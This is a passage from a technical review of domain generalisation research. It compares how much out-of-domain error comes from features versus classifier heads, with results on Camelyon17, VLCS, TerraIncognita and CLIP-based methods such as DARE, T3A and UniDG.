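Galstyan and colleagues measured the four parts on two datasets, neither of which is among the five. On their version of Colored MNIST, the first two parts were close to zero for most methods, even though error on unseen colours was high. The features still separated the digits within each domain, but a digit's position in feature space depended on its colour, so a head fitted to the training colours failed on unseen ones.

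The total error can stay high while its parts change greatly. With a weak invariance penalty, one method's error stayed above 70% throughout training. At first the network could not classify even the source digits. Later it could, and the error came from the other three parts instead.

Camelyon17 gave a different result. It has 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, which are the domains, and the task is to say whether an image contains tumour. The dataset's designers made tumours equally common in each hospital's images. Among the models that did well overall, the largest part of the error at unseen hospitals was inseparability, meaning that the features themselves were inadequate.

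Early in training, the features still differed clearly between hospitals, and at one of the two unseen hospitals most of the error came from the classifier head. As training continued, the features became more alike across hospitals, even under plain ERM. Training runs then varied widely in how well their features separated tumour from healthy tissue at unseen hospitals. Greater invariance coincided with worse features, but Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

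They then froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a classifier head. Compared with their ordinary ERM network, the error fell from 28.7% to 7.7% at one unseen hospital and from 16.4% to 13.8% at the other. This is weaker evidence for leaving features alone than it appears, because the ordinary network was a DenseNet-121 that started from random weights, so the comparison mixes the benefit of freezing with the benefit of pretraining.

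The error also depended on how the head was fitted. Removing weight decay, which keeps weights small, cut the error from 13.8% to 9.7%. Fitting the head with IRM gave an error of 14.7%.

### What a refitted head can absorb

A head fitted with target labels can gain accuracy for reasons that have little to do with general features, such as label shift. If class $k$ has share $p_k$ in the source images and $q_k$ in the target images, Liu and colleagues' correction amounts to adding $\log(q_k/p_k)$ to that class's score. Suppose raccoons make up 20% of the source animals and 80% of the target animals, and the rest are bobcats. If the old head gave an image a 10% chance of being a raccoon, the corrected chance is 64%. The new head can learn this correction by changing one constant per class, without using the features any better.

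The same constants can also correct for an unfamiliar background. If the scenery at a new camera shifts every feature vector by the same amount $\delta$, it adds $w_k\cdot\delta$ to the score of class $k$. The ideal constant for that class becomes

$$b'_k = b_k - w_k\cdot\delta + \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

Refitting gives a single value for each $b'_k$, so the resulting gain doesn't show how much came from class frequencies and how much from scenery. Refitting only these constants, and then the whole head, on the same number of images from each class would help separate the causes.

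A refitted head can also use features that are informative only in one place. At a camera where most night-time visitors are raccoons, the grey look of an infrared picture is evidence for "raccoon". A head fitted there can use that look to classify other pictures from the same camera accurately, but it would make mistakes where bobcats come at night. High accuracy after refitting therefore shows that the features are useful at that camera, but not necessarily in other domains.

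On VLCS, the new head may also learn how a collection labels street scenes that contain both a car and a person. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate head to each domain and compared the weight vectors for the same class. Their average cosine similarity was 0.81 on PACS, 0.63 on OfficeHome and 0.27 on VLCS, even though all the VLCS images are photographs. Differences in labelling and class mix could explain the low similarity on VLCS, but two heads with different weights can also make nearly the same predictions.

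Class frequencies probably don't account for the whole gain from refitting the classifier head on VLCS. Liu and colleagues gained 3.2 points there by correcting for class frequencies, while Iwasawa and Matsuo gained 10.4 by refitting the head, although the two studies used different networks. Class frequencies could account for a much larger share of the gain on TerraIncognita, which Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test.

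### The conflict with the results for CLIP

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods learn few new general features, which is nearly the opposite of Rosenfeld and colleagues' conclusion. On images that CLIP had matched badly with their class names, CLIPood averaged 57.1% accuracy and the model trained on the target domain averaged 75.8%.

That 18.7-point gap could come from the features or the head, because both numbers describe complete models. The alignment score doesn't separate the two either. Zero-shot CLIP uses the class-name vectors as its head, so a low score means that an image's features and that head match poorly. The features may still contain the information another head would need to classify the image correctly.

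On TerraIncognita, both the features and the classifier head seem to matter. In Gan and Wei's results, CoOp, which trains only CLIP's prompt, raised average accuracy from 33.4% to 47.2%. CLIPood, which changes the image features, reached 60.4%. Training the head's class vectors directly might have closed some of the remaining gap, since a prompt can produce only certain vectors.

The networks also differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which had more to learn from the source domains than CLIP did. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, training such a network's features as well as its head raised accuracy on PACS sketches by 31 points, so a network can evidently learn features from source images that work in a new style. The same images may add little to CLIP, which had already trained on many drawings.

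The two conclusions are at least partly compatible, because features can be good enough for a head fitted with target labels even if fine-tuning added little to them. A direct test could freeze CLIPood's features, refit the head with target labels and measure accuracy on the poorly aligned images. A score near 75.8% would suggest that the failure lies in the head, and a score near 57.1% that it lies in the features.

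### Finding a better head without target labels

Even if a good head exists, a method has to find it without target labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed DARE (domain-adjusted regression) for this. For each source domain $d$, it replaces the feature vector $z$ by

$$\Sigma_d^{-1/2}(z-\mu_d),$$

where $\mu_d$ is the domain's mean vector and $\Sigma_d$ its covariance matrix. Every source domain then has the same mean and spread, and DARE fits one head to the adjusted vectors. The target's mean and covariance are unknown, so DARE averages the sources' covariance adjustments and constrains the head so that a source domain's mean does not favour any class.

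The table gives average accuracy when every method fits a head to the same frozen ERM features without using target images. "Reweighted ERM" reduces the influence of large source domains.

| | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| OfficeHome | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

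DARE gains at most 3.2 points, far less than the 10 to 15% possible with target labels. On VLCS, it raised the similarity between the domains' best classifier heads from 0.27 to 0.65 without improving accuracy. It also estimates the adjustment for the target domain less accurately when that domain is unusual, with an error of 0.22 for PACS sketches and at most 0.05 for the other three styles.

IRM does better when it trains only the classifier head than when it trains the whole network. On DomainNet it now beats ERM by 1.9 points, whereas in 2020, when it trained the whole network, it trailed by 5.5. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that applying such penalties to the whole network may damage the features. But the penalty doesn't seem to help the head, since reweighted ERM does almost as well and a stronger IRM penalty lowered accuracy.

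Another option is to adjust the head during use, when unlabelled target images arrive. This goes beyond domain generalisation in the strict sense. Iwasawa and Matsuo's method, T3A, works as follows:

1. For each class, start a set that contains the source-trained head's weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Classify each new image with the old head, and add its scaled feature vector to the set of the predicted class.
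3. Drop the vectors with the least confident predictions.
4. Average each set to get a new weight vector for the class, and classify the image with these new vectors.

If the old head can recognise a few of the clearer sketched horses, their feature vectors move the "horse" weights towards sketches, which may help with less clear ones. Iwasawa and Matsuo report an average gain of 1.5 points over ERM on four datasets with a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues report smaller gains for this method when they compare it with their own, UniDG, which also updates the feature extractor and limits how far the features can move.

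| | No adjustment | T3A (head only) | UniDG (features and head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.2 | 83.9 | 89.0 |
| VLCS | 76.7 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| OfficeHome | 67.1 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 45.9 | 45.6 | 52.9 |

On TerraIncognita, the old head is wrong more than half the time, so many vectors probably end up in the wrong set. T3A also averages each set regardless of its size, so the new weights don't directly reflect how common each class is. Refitting the head with labels avoids both problems, which may explain much of the gap on VLCS, where refitting gains 10.4 points and T3A gains 0.6.

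UniDG's larger gains suggest that the features could be improved too, but Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the gains is hard to interpret. The penalty on moving the features raised average accuracy by 3.3 points when used alone, even though it is zero at the start by definition and so should leave the network unchanged.

Changing the features is also risky. Tent, which updates a network to make its predictions more confident, lowered TerraIncognita accuracy from 45.9% to 37.1% in the same comparison. A version that updates only the head lowered it to 43.6%.

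### Results since 2025

The strongest recent evidence for working on the features comes from Lyou and colleagues (2026), whose method did nearly as well on PACS with fixed random class vectors as with CLIP's, so the network did not have to learn a good head. This doesn't refute Rosenfeld and colleagues, because ERM's features may contain enough information for a head fitted with target labels, while Lyou and colleagues' training arranges the features so that a head chosen without those labels also works.

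Recent methods for continual test-time adaptation, where the target domain keeps changing during use, also differ on which part to adjust. *TestDG* (2025) updates the feature extractor and the head together to make the features of successive test domains more alike. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) freezes the source-trained extractor and keeps each class's average source vector as a fixed reference point. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the source-trained head's weights as its initial reference points, as T3A does, and updates them with incoming images so that the target features don't drift away from them. Refitting a head with target labels before and after adaptation would show whether the features themselves had improved.
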